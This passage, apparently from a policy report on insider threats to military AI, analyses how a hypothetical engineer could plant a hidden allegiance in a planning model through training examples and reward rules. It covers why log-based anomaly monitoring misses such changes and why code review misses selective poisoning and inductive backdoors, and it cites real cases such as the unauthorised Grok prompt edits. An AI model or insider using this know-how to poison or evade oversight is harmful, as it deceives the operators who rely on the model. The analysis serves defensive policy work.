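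Others did not know whom to tell. Some full-time members said the supervisor, some the special security officer, and some both. Part-time members rated their understanding of reporting at an average of 7.9 out of 10, yet most had almost no experience of it and said they would be unsure what to do in a real incident. Some of them thought their responsibility ended once they had told a supervisor.

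The results on training are harder to interpret. Full-time members rated it 8.3 out of 10, but the Air Force Inspector General also reported that 80 percent of the 199 found security training ineffective and wanted group discussions instead. Perhaps people thought they had received plenty of training but learned little from it. Many described it as something to tick off before going back to work.

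Supervisors had further reasons to keep matters informal. Formal discipline for members on federal duty, as Teixeira was, had to go through a squadron in Maryland, which took time. Some leaders also avoided formal letters because they could hurt a member's chances of promotion. These leaders regarded a memo as a serious warning, but many members considered it a mild rebuke.

The fear of overreaction was partly justified. The inspector general believed security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access if they had known everything. His supervisors would then have lost a technician and perhaps ended the career of someone they thought was merely too curious. In hindsight that would have been a very small loss, but the supervisors had to decide without knowing about the Discord posts.

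This evidence comes from one unit, and people questioned after a scandal have reasons to make their silence look innocent, so it does not show how often colleagues elsewhere stay quiet. But similar pressures probably exist on the planning model's team. If a colleague notices that the engineer has changed a reward rule without explaining why, the most likely explanation is carelessness. If the colleague reports him to security, the engineer could lose his clearance and the team could miss its release date. The colleague will probably mention the change to the team leader, who knows the engineer well and needs the model by Friday.

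An employer could make reporting easier by letting colleagues question a change without accusing the person who made it. A colleague could ask for a specialist to examine the reward rule, and the specialist could bring in the insider threat program if the explanation was unconvincing. More people would probably report concerns this way, because an innocent engineer would lose at most an hour.

### What monitoring would show of a model trainer's day

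Monitoring concentrates on printers, removable media, uploads and exports because a leaker has to get information out. The engineer in the planning case moves out only a model that his manager has approved for release.

Audit logs cover more than departures. The National Insider Threat Task Force reproduces a list of auditable events that includes creating, changing and deleting files, so the logs could contain the engineer's act. A second list, of events that indicate a violation, includes downloading, printing, running unauthorised programs, using administrator powers after hours and switching off the audit system. An engineer who used his own account to change a file he was supposed to work on would do none of these things.

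The table compares ordinary work on the planning model with what the same log entry could hide.

| Entry in the log | Ordinary reason | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| New examples in the training data | The model handles some requests badly | Examples in which the general wins close calls |
| A changed reward rule | The model's answers are too long | A small preference for the general's requests |
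| Several training runs in a row | The engineer is comparing settings | He is checking how strong the favour is |
| A deleted test | The test was out of date | It would have revealed the favour |
| Work late at night | A deadline, or free time on the computers | He wants no one to look over his shoulder |

A log normally shows who made a change and when. To tell the second column from the third, someone has to read the examples or the rule and understand how they will affect the model. A security analyst who spent years on document leaks will probably need help to do that.

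#### Why a statistical baseline separates them poorly

Some monitoring software learns each user's normal behaviour and raises an alert when the user departs from it. The software often measures this departure in standard deviations from the user's average, where the standard deviation describes how much the behaviour usually varies from day to day.

Suppose a clerk prints an average of five pages a day, with a standard deviation of five. One evening she prints 200, which is 39 standard deviations above her average. Any sensible threshold would flag it.

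Now suppose the engineer changes an average of 60 training files a day, with a standard deviation of 20. If he alters three more files to favour the general, his total for that day is likely to be about 63, or 0.15 standard deviations above average. Analysts who set the threshold low enough to catch him would receive an alert on almost half of his working days. These figures are invented, but the reason he is harder to catch than the clerk doesn't depend on them. His harmful act is much smaller than hers relative to the normal work each of them does.

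More data about the engineer's habits would not help much, because his habits don't have to change. Comparing him with other engineers may not help much either, because people who tune models experiment constantly, and a colleague testing a new method might look far stranger than he does.

The volume of alerts is also a problem. If the four AI suppliers in the earlier example monitored the 184 uncleared people with the most power over their models for 250 working days a year, the software would assess 46,000 days of work. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to review 460 false alerts a year, nearly two every working day. A day of tampering that looked like ordinary work would also have only a 1 percent chance of being flagged.

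Judging whether real programs do better than this requires reliable error rates, which the cases cannot supply. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira show how insiders got through, but not how many loyal employees the same systems flagged or how many would-be leakers gave up. The best-documented results are individual cases. The NSA's alerts missed Snowden, whose job gave him an ordinary reason to handle so many files, as a model trainer's would. An audit quickly exposed Aragoncillo, who had no such reason for his searches.

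The task force advises programs to refine their triggers with statistical methods. Analysts need confirmed cases to do that well, but nobody has reported a planted allegiance in a deployed military model, so they would have to practise on changes that testers had inserted.

#### Where monitoring could still help

Better triggers would compare an engineer's changes with his assigned work. An alert for every altered reward rule would be useless, but an alert for a change with no matching task might be manageable. It would catch a careless saboteur, but it would also flag many colleagues who meant no harm. An engineer assigned to improve the allocation of aircraft could still make the harmful change under that task without triggering the alert.

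Monitoring should detect the steps around the change more easily than the change itself. An engineer may need access to someone else's files or want to delete a log entry. Snowden borrowed colleagues' credentials, and an engineer who did the same could set off existing triggers. A foreign service might also ask an engineer it had recruited to steal the model's weights, which would mean moving a very large amount of data.

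Detailed records also help investigate a suspicion. If testers found that the planning model favoured the general, screen captures and keystrokes could help show who had written the decisive examples and whether he had copied them. That matters because the engineer could claim that the bias arose on its own. The employer must keep the records for years, though, because the bias might go unnoticed for that long.

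### Monitoring as a deterrent, and what it costs

Monitoring may deter people even if it rarely catches anyone. The minimum standards require employees to sign agreements acknowledging that the agency monitors them, and networks must display banners that repeat the warning. The planning model's engineer would know that his name was attached to every change. He would also have to worry that a better test two years from now could expose the favour and lead investigators back to his account.

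Teixeira's conduct is mixed evidence for deterrence. He reportedly worried that someone would catch him typing out documents in the secure building, so he took them home and photographed them instead. Fear of discovery made him change his method but not stop, and the leaks became worse. An engineer might likewise abandon an obvious change to the reward rule and make a less obvious one to the data. Deterrence probably works best on people who are still undecided and on those who cannot find another method.

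Insider threat monitoring considerably reduces employees' privacy. The personnel records that the National Insider Threat Task Force lists as useful include mental health and substance abuse records, deductions from pay to settle debts, and equal opportunity complaints. An engineer who knew that a discrimination complaint could end up in an insider threat file might decide not to make one. The task force does tell agencies to involve lawyers, privacy officials and whistleblower protection officials when they set up a program.

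Monitoring employees is hard to reconcile with offering them confidential help. If an employee assistance program refuses to hand over information, some insider threat programs let a more senior official decide. Under that procedure, Hanssen could not have had the confidentiality he said he needed before asking for financial advice. An agency may find one dangerous person in these files but deter others from seeking early help that would have kept them out of trouble.

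Close monitoring could also harm the team's safety work. Engineers find faults in a model partly by sharing strange results and admitting mistakes. If every odd change can start a security inquiry, some engineers will make their changes sound routine, and reviewers will learn less. Too much trust is also risky, as Teixeira's unit found. A reasonable compromise is to monitor the training systems closely and tell staff exactly what the program collects, but leave medical and counselling records alone unless there is a specific concern.

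Whistleblowers present a harder problem. The executive order forbids programs to deter lawful, protected disclosures, such as a proper report to an inspector general. But suppose a colleague discovers that the planning model favours the general, does not trust her managers, and copies the training examples to show an inspector general. The software may flag her within the hour for moving data out of its usual place, even though the engineer who planted the examples has triggered no alert.

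## Vetting engineers at commercial AI firms

The rules on insider threat programs, like those on clearances, do not cover many engineers at commercial AI firms. In the invented supply chain of 400 people, 46 uncleared people could make a substantial change to the model on their own or override its controls. If the planning model's engineer is one of the 46 and works on fine-tuning at the AI firm, the government will not investigate him, so his employer has to decide how far to look into his loyalties.

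### Which firms supply the armed forces, and what they do about spies

OpenAI and Google are among the companies that reached agreements with the Department of Defense in May 2026 to speed up military use of advanced AI, according to *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS. xAI also supplies the department, as Anthropic did until the department began replacing its models.

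These firms publish little about how they vet their staff, but their recruitment is easier to follow. The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, from November 2026, reports that AI firms are hiring former intelligence officers, mostly at salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in 2024 and is now advertising for a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Anthropic has added a former deputy director of the CIA and a former NSA cybersecurity director to an advisory council. The firms evidently take espionage seriously, but this recruitment doesn't show which engineers they check or how deeply. A security consultant told the newspaper that demand for former intelligence officers exceeds supply, so a labelling subcontractor will probably struggle to hire any.

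The government may not know much about how commercial AI firms guard against insider threats. On 7 October 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director about insiders at these firms. His letter, which is not binding, asked the defence department to find out what counterintelligence measures the firms have, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. According to IANS, he warned that an insider could leak information, steal a model's weights or plant a backdoor in a military system. He accepted that the leading firms have security programmes but doubted that they could deal with the threat alone.

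### Two prosecutions

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had stolen thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. It also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

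The other case has not reached trial. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The authorities arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. On 6 November, he pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting communications.

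Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Government investigators might have found such foreign contacts, but only if he already had them when he applied for the job.

OpenAI's security staff did well to find the recorder so quickly, but they had a physical object to find. Ding's uploads left copies in an account that investigators could search. The planning model's engineer would leave neither kind of evidence. No known prosecution concerns an AI company employee who planted an allegiance in a model, which may be because nobody has done it or because nobody has noticed.

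### What a private employer can find out

A firm can ask an engineer almost anything that appears on Standard Form 86, but it has far fewer ways to check the answers.

| Subject | Government investigators | Private employer |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's account of his past | Standard Form 86, on which a lie can be a crime | A company form, on which a lie usually costs only the job |
| Arrests | FBI records, with alerts about new entries | Court records and commercial searches |
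| Large cash deposits | Banks' confidential reports | Whatever he discloses |
| Foreign travel | Official travel records | Whatever he discloses |
| Contact with foreign spies | Intelligence files | Whatever he or his references disclose |
| Trouble in an earlier cleared job | Shared clearance databases | References |
| Changes to training data | Normally nothing | The firm's own development records |

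Employer vetting is weakest where a foreign intelligence service is involved, which is where government vetting works best. The last row is the exception, because a firm that combined its development records with a modest background check would have information about the engineer's work that government investigators don't normally see.

#### California's law on investigative reports

Many leading AI firms are based in California. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that commissions an outside background report on someone to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them ask for a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage. Lyons said the law can prevent companies from checking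 for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves.

He is right that real agents could learn from the report which of their contacts a firm had found. But most people a firm checks are loyal, and some reports will confuse two people with the same name or mistake a cousin's employer for a foreign ministry. The right to see a copy lets an innocent engineer correct such errors. The law also lets a firm order the check, provided it tells the engineer. Firms might avoid some of these duties by having their own staff make the inquiries, which may be one more reason to hire former intelligence officers.

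#### Discrimination law

Federal law limits how a firm may use vetting results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids them to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents. Both laws make exceptions for certain security requirements that the government imposes. A firm that vets its fine-tuners without a legal or contractual requirement to do so probably can't rely on those exceptions.

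A firm that gave a long questionnaire only to engineers born in China would therefore risk a lawsuit. Giving the same questionnaire to everyone who can change a reward rule would be much safer legally. It would also be better for security, since an engineer who secretly favours an American general is quite likely to be American.

### A workforce that comes largely from abroad

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in July 2023 that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad. Just Security cites this estimate alongside newer figures from the think tank MacroPolo. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 percent earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo counted researchers worldwide, so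 its figures do not update the 70 percent estimate, but they suggest that American firms will keep recruiting from abroad.

Some campaigners want the government to look harder at these employees. Amy Kremer, who chairs a group called Humans First, told Fox News Digital that AI firms' secrets are a matter of national security and that a spy can do harm without stealing a whole model. A foreign government can put pressure on an engineer whose parents still live in that country, and both men in the recent cases are foreign nationals.

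Two cases are too few to show that foreign staff are more likely to betray an employer. If 70 percent of a workforce were born or educated abroad, two offenders picked at random would both come from that group about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent). The 70 percent estimate covers leading researchers and may not fit engineers in general, but the same reasoning applies to any firm with many foreign staff.

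### How export rules treat foreign staff

Export law is the government's strongest means of controlling who works on what at a commercial AI firm. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats it as an export to the colleague's country of nationality, and the firm may need a licence first. Makers of aircraft and computer chips have worked under this "deemed export" rule for decades.

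Such companies usually write a technology control plan, a set of procedures governing who may see controlled technology. Just Security explains how a plan might work at an AI firm. Most employees would need no licence because they would never see anything controlled. The firm would log staff prompts to its internal models and the resulting outputs, since a powerful model can produce controlled information on request. For each remaining employee, the firm would apply for an individual licence and keep that person away from the work while the application was pending. Nationals of some partner countries may see certain technology without a licence. There is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, and under the stricter rules for military technology the government's policy is to deny licences for them.

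#### The licence demand on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic barred its foreign employees from both models and, because it could not sort its users by nationality, suspended the models for all users. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. Its decision covered only those two models, and it remains free to make a similar demand of another firm.

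For 18 days, the government excluded a large group of people without assessing any of them individually. The exclusion would have cut off a hostile agent with a foreign passport along with many loyal colleagues, but an American with the same intentions could have kept access. Just Security prefers a test already in the military export rules. That test lets certain companies consider a person's "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents, instead of relying on nationality alone.

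Even this better test mainly covers what a person might learn and pass on. The fine-tuner could write his examples for the general without seeing any controlled technology. Export rules also do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Alfozan is a permanent resident, according to Mint, so a firm that vetted only the people these rules cover would have had no reason to vet him.

### The SL5 draft's private clearances

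The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains the most detailed public plan for private vetting. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI firms to be able to withstand the most capable hostile states by 2028 or 2029. They assume an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security officials at OpenAI and Anthropic advised on the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

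Under the plan, a firm assigns each job one of five sensitivity levels and reviews the assignment at least once a year. Every employee fills in a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modelled on the government's form, and the firm checks the answers against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Employees at higher levels have additional duties.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
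| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, and agreement to two-person rules |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of model weights, intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving the firm |

The firm rescreens employees every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, as well as when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. Over five years, a level 1 employee would have three routine rescreenings and a level 5 employee, in the most sensitive work, only four. Even the longer interval is much better than the government's old practice of reinvestigating people every five years. The AI firm in the invented supply chain has 220 employees and would need to do about 150 to 200 rescreenings a year, depending on how many people worked at each level.

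Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these measures would be enough, because a firm may not be able to learn enough about its staff. They call private vetting "inherently limited", and the first open question they list is whether it can suffice without government help. The way the draft sorts staff raises another difficulty.

### Whether the levels reach the people who write training data

A job's level depends on its access to critical infrastructure and "covered models", which are models the firm considers capable enough to need this protection. The top level is for people with custody of the weights. This makes sense as a defense against theft, since a spy needs the weights to steal a whole model.

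The planning model's engineer does not need to copy them. He could write examples and scoring rules in an ordinary office and let a colleague run the training job. Under a plan that bases levels on custody, the colleague might reach level 5 while the engineer stays at level 3 or below. The supervisor who writes instructions for a hundred labellers might be rated lower still. A small model for allotting fuel and aircraft might not count as a covered model, in which case access to it would not raise anyone's level.

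The draft does give firms some reason to rate these jobs more highly. Its list of assets to protect includes inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor. Under the draft, firms should also hold outside data in a separate area until automated checks, and people where necessary, have examined it for such attacks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated adversary. The labelling subcontractor's data would go through this screening, but examples the engineer wrote inside the firm would not count as outside data.

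A firm could correct the ratings by asking whether the person in each job could take the model, and whether they could change what it does without a competent colleague noticing. It would then assign the level that the more worrying answer called for. Just Security recommends the most rigorous checks for staff who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. This only partly covers the second risk, because an engineer could add a preference for one general without disabling any safeguards, although the same people often have the power to do both.

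Rating him correctly would require interviews with his references and reports about his foreign contacts and travel. These sources are more likely to expose a foreign agent than an admirer of the general.

### The 2026 memorandum and its October deadline

In June, a week before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI for national security. It gave the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. Partnerships "may include" shared intelligence about threats, joint tests of AI systems and help with personnel vetting. A company can therefore decline, and agencies can meet the requirement without vetting anybody.

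Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommended vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, because AI firms face hostile states that no company can handle alone. Their report, *AI Security Priorities*, drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, but these participants did not rate such vetting among the ten most important measures.

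The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. Senator Banks sent his letter four days later, which suggests he did not consider the problem solved. In mid-October NSA (2026) announced guidance it had produced with other agencies on preparing for and managing AI incidents. The announcement came from its Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently the new name of the centre that was to run the partnerships. When the Justice Department announced the arrest at OpenAI, the Director of National Intelligence promised to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats but did not mention vetting. As of mid-November, no agency appears to have announced a vetting programme for AI firms, though an unannounced one could exist.

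A more relevant clause in the memorandum requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should discourage a supplier from quietly replacing a model already in service. It would do less to stop the engineer, because he makes his change before delivery. The firm would submit the next version of the planning model with the preference for the general already in it, and the government would approve it.

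#### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress had already passed a broader measure, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the department must write a security framework for AI systems that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering. It must then apply the framework to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, by changing its procurement rules or in some similar way. These duties would apply because of the AI work, so they could cover engineers who never see classified information.

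It is uncertain how much the framework will require. The department has to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favour speed, because the defence secretary told staff in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins". The department had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026, and in July Basumallik and colleagues were still waiting to see how it would balance security and speed.

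The bills for fiscal year 2027 contain further AI provisions, but a bill that has only left committee imposes no duties on firms. The Senate's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), left committee on 15 June. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a draft amendment to the House bill, dated 16 June, that dealt with highly advanced AI that adversaries might acquire or steal. The draft proposed a plan for limiting the spread of such systems, possibly borrowing from the Department of Energy's handling of restricted information.

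### Three ways to vet the people whom clearances miss

The government could grant security clearances to more of the firm's staff, help the firm vet them, or have cleared teams build separate military versions of the model. Each option would affect the 46 people in the hypothetical supply chain who can act alone but have no clearance.

Clearing all 46 would give investigators the fullest records and lead to continuous vetting. It would also require new rules, because most of the 46 do not need access to secrets. Non-citizens could rarely be cleared. If 20 were non-citizens (an invented but plausible number), the firm would have to move them to other work or leave them unchecked.

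The government would also have to supervise more firms, and it already struggles to supervise those it has. *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*, a commentary on a GAO study, describes a memo that the head of DCSA sent to the department in June 2023. The agency had the resources for only 25 to 30 percent of the inspections and other oversight that cleared companies require. It asked for 436 more staff, but by September 2025 the department had adopted neither this proposal nor two cheaper ones. In fiscal year 2023 DCSA completed about a third of its required security reviews. For each year that a review is late, inspectors find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. The department has promised a plan by the end of 2026. Until the agency has more staff, an AI firm could enter the system and wait years for an inspection. Even if the inspection happened on time, the inspector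 might not know how to read a reward rule.

Helping the firm vet its own staff would be cheaper and would cover non-citizens. The firm would send the 46 names to an agency, which would search its files and reply with a recommendation. Just Security points out that the sensitive information could stay with the government, which would ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules. It also suggests that Congress could override parts of those rules for a small number of sensitive AI jobs.

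A drawback of checking engineers against an agency's files is that an engineer could lose his position because of a file that neither he nor his manager may read. Clearance holders can contest a revocation, and a fair scheme would need to give engineers a similar right. The programme ought to cover the firm's executives too, but they would be the ones running it. The agency's files would also probably hold nothing on someone loyal to an American general.

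NSPM-11 also allows agencies to use customised models, or build their own, where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. How much protection a cleared team would add depends on which model it starts from. If it gives the finished commercial model some extra training on military plans, all 46 people have already had a chance to alter that model, and an allegiance they had planted might survive the extra training. If it starts from the pretrained model, it can avoid the work of the firm's 20 powerful fine-tuners, but at least 16 people would still have power over that model: ten from data and pretraining and six executives.

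The earlier start costs more, because the team has to repeat months of general fine-tuning. It also delays the result, even though the same memorandum orders agencies to adopt the newest models quickly and close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. A delay of a few months may be acceptable for a planning model that needs detailed knowledge of fuel and aircraft, but it may be too long for a model that defends military networks.

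The best choice for the planning model is probably a cleared team that starts from the pretrained model, with government-assisted vetting for the 16 or so people whose work the team inherits. The government would then run full investigations only on those with the most detailed control over the model's behaviour, and the firm could keep its foreign researchers in pretraining. Clearing the rest of the staff would add heavily to DCSA's workload and provide little extra protection.

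A cleared team also has a weakness, because fewer people review its work. It might have a dozen members, whereas dozens of people work on the commercial model and read one another's changes. If the planning model's engineer joined the team and passed his investigation, fewer colleagues could notice what he did to the reward rule, and the firm could not simply bring in an uncleared specialist to check it.

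## Limiting what one trusted engineer can change

Vetting is meant to keep disloyal people off the team, but an employer can also assume that it will sometimes fail and limit what any one member can change alone. The leak cases offer little guidance on setting such limits, but a few other insiders have altered systems, as the planning model's engineer does.

### Insiders who altered systems

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed a new line in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The line told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

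One employee was able to make a public product favour two named men, and outsiders discovered the change because they could read the product's instructions. Vetting would probably not have prevented it, because investigators look for disloyalty and would not find it in a well-meaning employee. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

On 14 May somebody changed Grok's instructions again, and it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Users noticed almost at once. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the existing code review. xAI did not name the person or explain how the review had failed, so outsiders cannot judge whether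 vetting would have helped. The company promised to add checks, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish the instructions. In July a congressional task force asked what those checks were (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

Both changes were in plain text. Newsday reported that one of the instructions xAI later posted was for Grok to be "extremely skeptical". Anybody can read a line like that and object to it, but a preference for a particular general in a model's weights can't be found by reading them.

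ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and accused him of "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, but called some reports of the damage exaggerated, according to BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging a deliberate attack on its training infrastructure (The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024)). The suit also accused him of tampering with code and demanded a public apology, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. These are the company's allegations, not a court's findings, and the reports do not explain how it traced the interference to him.

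If ByteDance is right, an intern on an advertising technology team could disrupt a model's training without anyone's approval. A background check would have found an outstanding young researcher. A few months after his dismissal, a paper he wrote as first author with colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University won an award at the NeurIPS conference (Yicai's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*). His apparent motive was dissatisfaction with how the company shared out its resources (Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*), a complaint he is unlikely to have had before he joined.

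The best-documented case, which did not involve AI, is that of Davis Lu, who had been a software developer at a company in Ohio for more than ten years when a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. He then planted code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profiles, and wrote a "kill switch" that would lock everyone out if the company ever disabled his account. The switch activated on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and he received four years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

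Lu was exposed because the company found the first malicious code while investigating a server crash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. Investigators then traced the code to his user account and to a development server that only he could access, according to the security company Bitdefender. His grievance began in 2018, so no check when he was hired in 2007 could have found it.

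The Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, found a similar pattern in a 2005 study of 49 cases of insider sabotage. A bad experience at work set off most of the attacks, and most of the attackers had already worried the people around them. About 30 percent had been arrested before, so a criminal records check would have raised questions about some of them. The victims usually discovered the sabotage only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working.

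Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI, likewise say that most known human insiders become threats after they join. But the record is biased towards saboteurs whose work somebody noticed, and the altered planning model would not cause a crash that prompts an inquiry. Lu's conviction may also be a weak legal precedent for the engineer's case. Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has tested whether computer fraud law covers an employee who subverts a model through access he is supposed to have.

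### How two-person control works with nuclear weapons

The American armed forces faced an extreme version of this problem during the Cold War, when one unstable or disloyal person might have damaged or used a nuclear weapon. They adopted two-person control, which requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or its critical parts. Each must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

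The forces also vet people who work with nuclear weapons more closely than ordinary clearance holders. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the 1960s, a commander or other certifying official reviews candidates' security investigations, medical histories and conduct before letting them near the weapons. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must then report anything that might affect their reliability, including a new prescription or trouble at home. The official can suspend someone from nuclear duties for a few days and then reinstate them. In principle, that makes a report less drastic than the ones Teixeira's supervisors were afraid to make.

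In the mid-1970s the program covered more than 100,000 people and removed about 4 percent of them a year, often for alcohol, drugs or poor conduct and hardly ever for disloyalty. With thousands of removals a year, the program presumably missed some unreliable people, which suggests why the armed forces also wanted two-person control to limit what those people could do.

#### The NSA after Snowden

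Edward Snowden copied files for months while working alone as an administrator. Within weeks of the first newspaper stories in June 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander announced a two-person rule for system administrators, one of many measures in a programme called Secure the Net.

The Department of Defense's Inspector General audited seven of these measures, all concerning users with special privileges, and reported in August 2016 that the agency had carried out four of them at least in part. The agency had introduced two-person access controls for its data centres and machine rooms, but it did not consistently lock the server racks and other sensitive equipment inside them. It had not extended a stronger log-in procedure to every high-risk user, fully installed the technology for overseeing what privileged users did, or effectively reduced the number of privileged users.

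The NSA had three years, a large budget and a very public reason to get this right. An AI firm racing a competitor to release its next model has less reason to accept delays. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the controls they recommend slow engineers down enough to discourage firms from adopting them.

To limit what an engineer can change in a planning model, two-person control has to apply to training data and reward rules, so that a colleague must approve anything the engineer writes before it reaches the model. Two-person control over the machine room alone would not cover these changes.

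### Why a second reviewer may only halve the risk

The case for such a rule looks very strong if engineers are paired at random. The earlier screening example assumed that two engineers in 5,000, or 1 in 2,500, were disloyal. At that rate, both engineers in a random pair would be disloyal about once in 6.25 million pairs (2,500 × 2,500).

That figure is correct only if loyal reviewers notice every harmful change. If they notice only half, a disloyal author will get a harmful change through about half the time, even though almost all reviewers are loyal. The chance that a randomly chosen author is disloyal and succeeds is then about 1 in 5,000. That is half the risk without review, but 1,250 times the first estimate.

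| Share of harmful changes an honest reviewer notices | Chance that a random author is disloyal and succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,500 |
| 50% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | About 1 in 25,000 |
| 99% | About 1 in 240,000 |
| All | 1 in 6.25 million |

At every level below about 99 percent, nearly all the remaining risk comes from honest reviewers who miss something, so vetting reviewers more strictly would barely change the figures. Even if the firm could guarantee that every reviewer was loyal, the figure in the 50 percent row would still be 1 in 5,000.

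A second honest reviewer who also notices half the harmful changes would reduce the risk to about 1 in 10,000, provided the two notice different things. Reviewers with the same training and checklist will tend to overlook the same changes, so the second reviewer then reduces the risk by less.

The calculation leaves out deterrence, which strengthens the case for review. An engineer who faces an even chance of discovery may decide not to try. But a reviewer who spots a lopsided reward rule will probably ask for a correction without suspecting the engineer who wrote it, and the engineer can apologise and submit a better-disguised version the next week. If he can make three attempts and the odds stay the same, the chance that at least one gets through is 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³). For review to deter anyone, a firm has to keep a record of rejected changes and occasionally check who submitted them.

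### Why a harmful change is hard to recognise

Two-person control suits nuclear weapons because a checklist sets out nearly every step, so a technician can tell when his partner opens the wrong panel. Engineers who tune a model have no such list to check each other's work against. Their job is to experiment, and the correct reward rule is whichever one makes the model better.

Suppose the engineer submits 400 new training examples, and in 12 of them the general wins a close contest for aircraft. Each of the 12 includes sound military reasons, so a colleague who read all 400 could agree with every one. The fault is in the selection of the 12, since in an honest set other commanders would have won about as many close contests as the general. The colleague would have to count the winners to notice this, and he would do so only if he thought to check whether somebody was favouring a commander.

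A conscientious reviewer could read every example in a training set and still miss a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learned both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from training data that contained neither. They knew of no technique for detecting such data.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce. On a cleared team of a dozen, perhaps two or three members understand how a new reward rule will change the way fuel is allotted. If one of them wrote the rule and any others are on leave, the approval will come from someone who can confirm only that the code runs. The change will then have two signatures, but only one signer will have the knowledge that two-person control requires of both.

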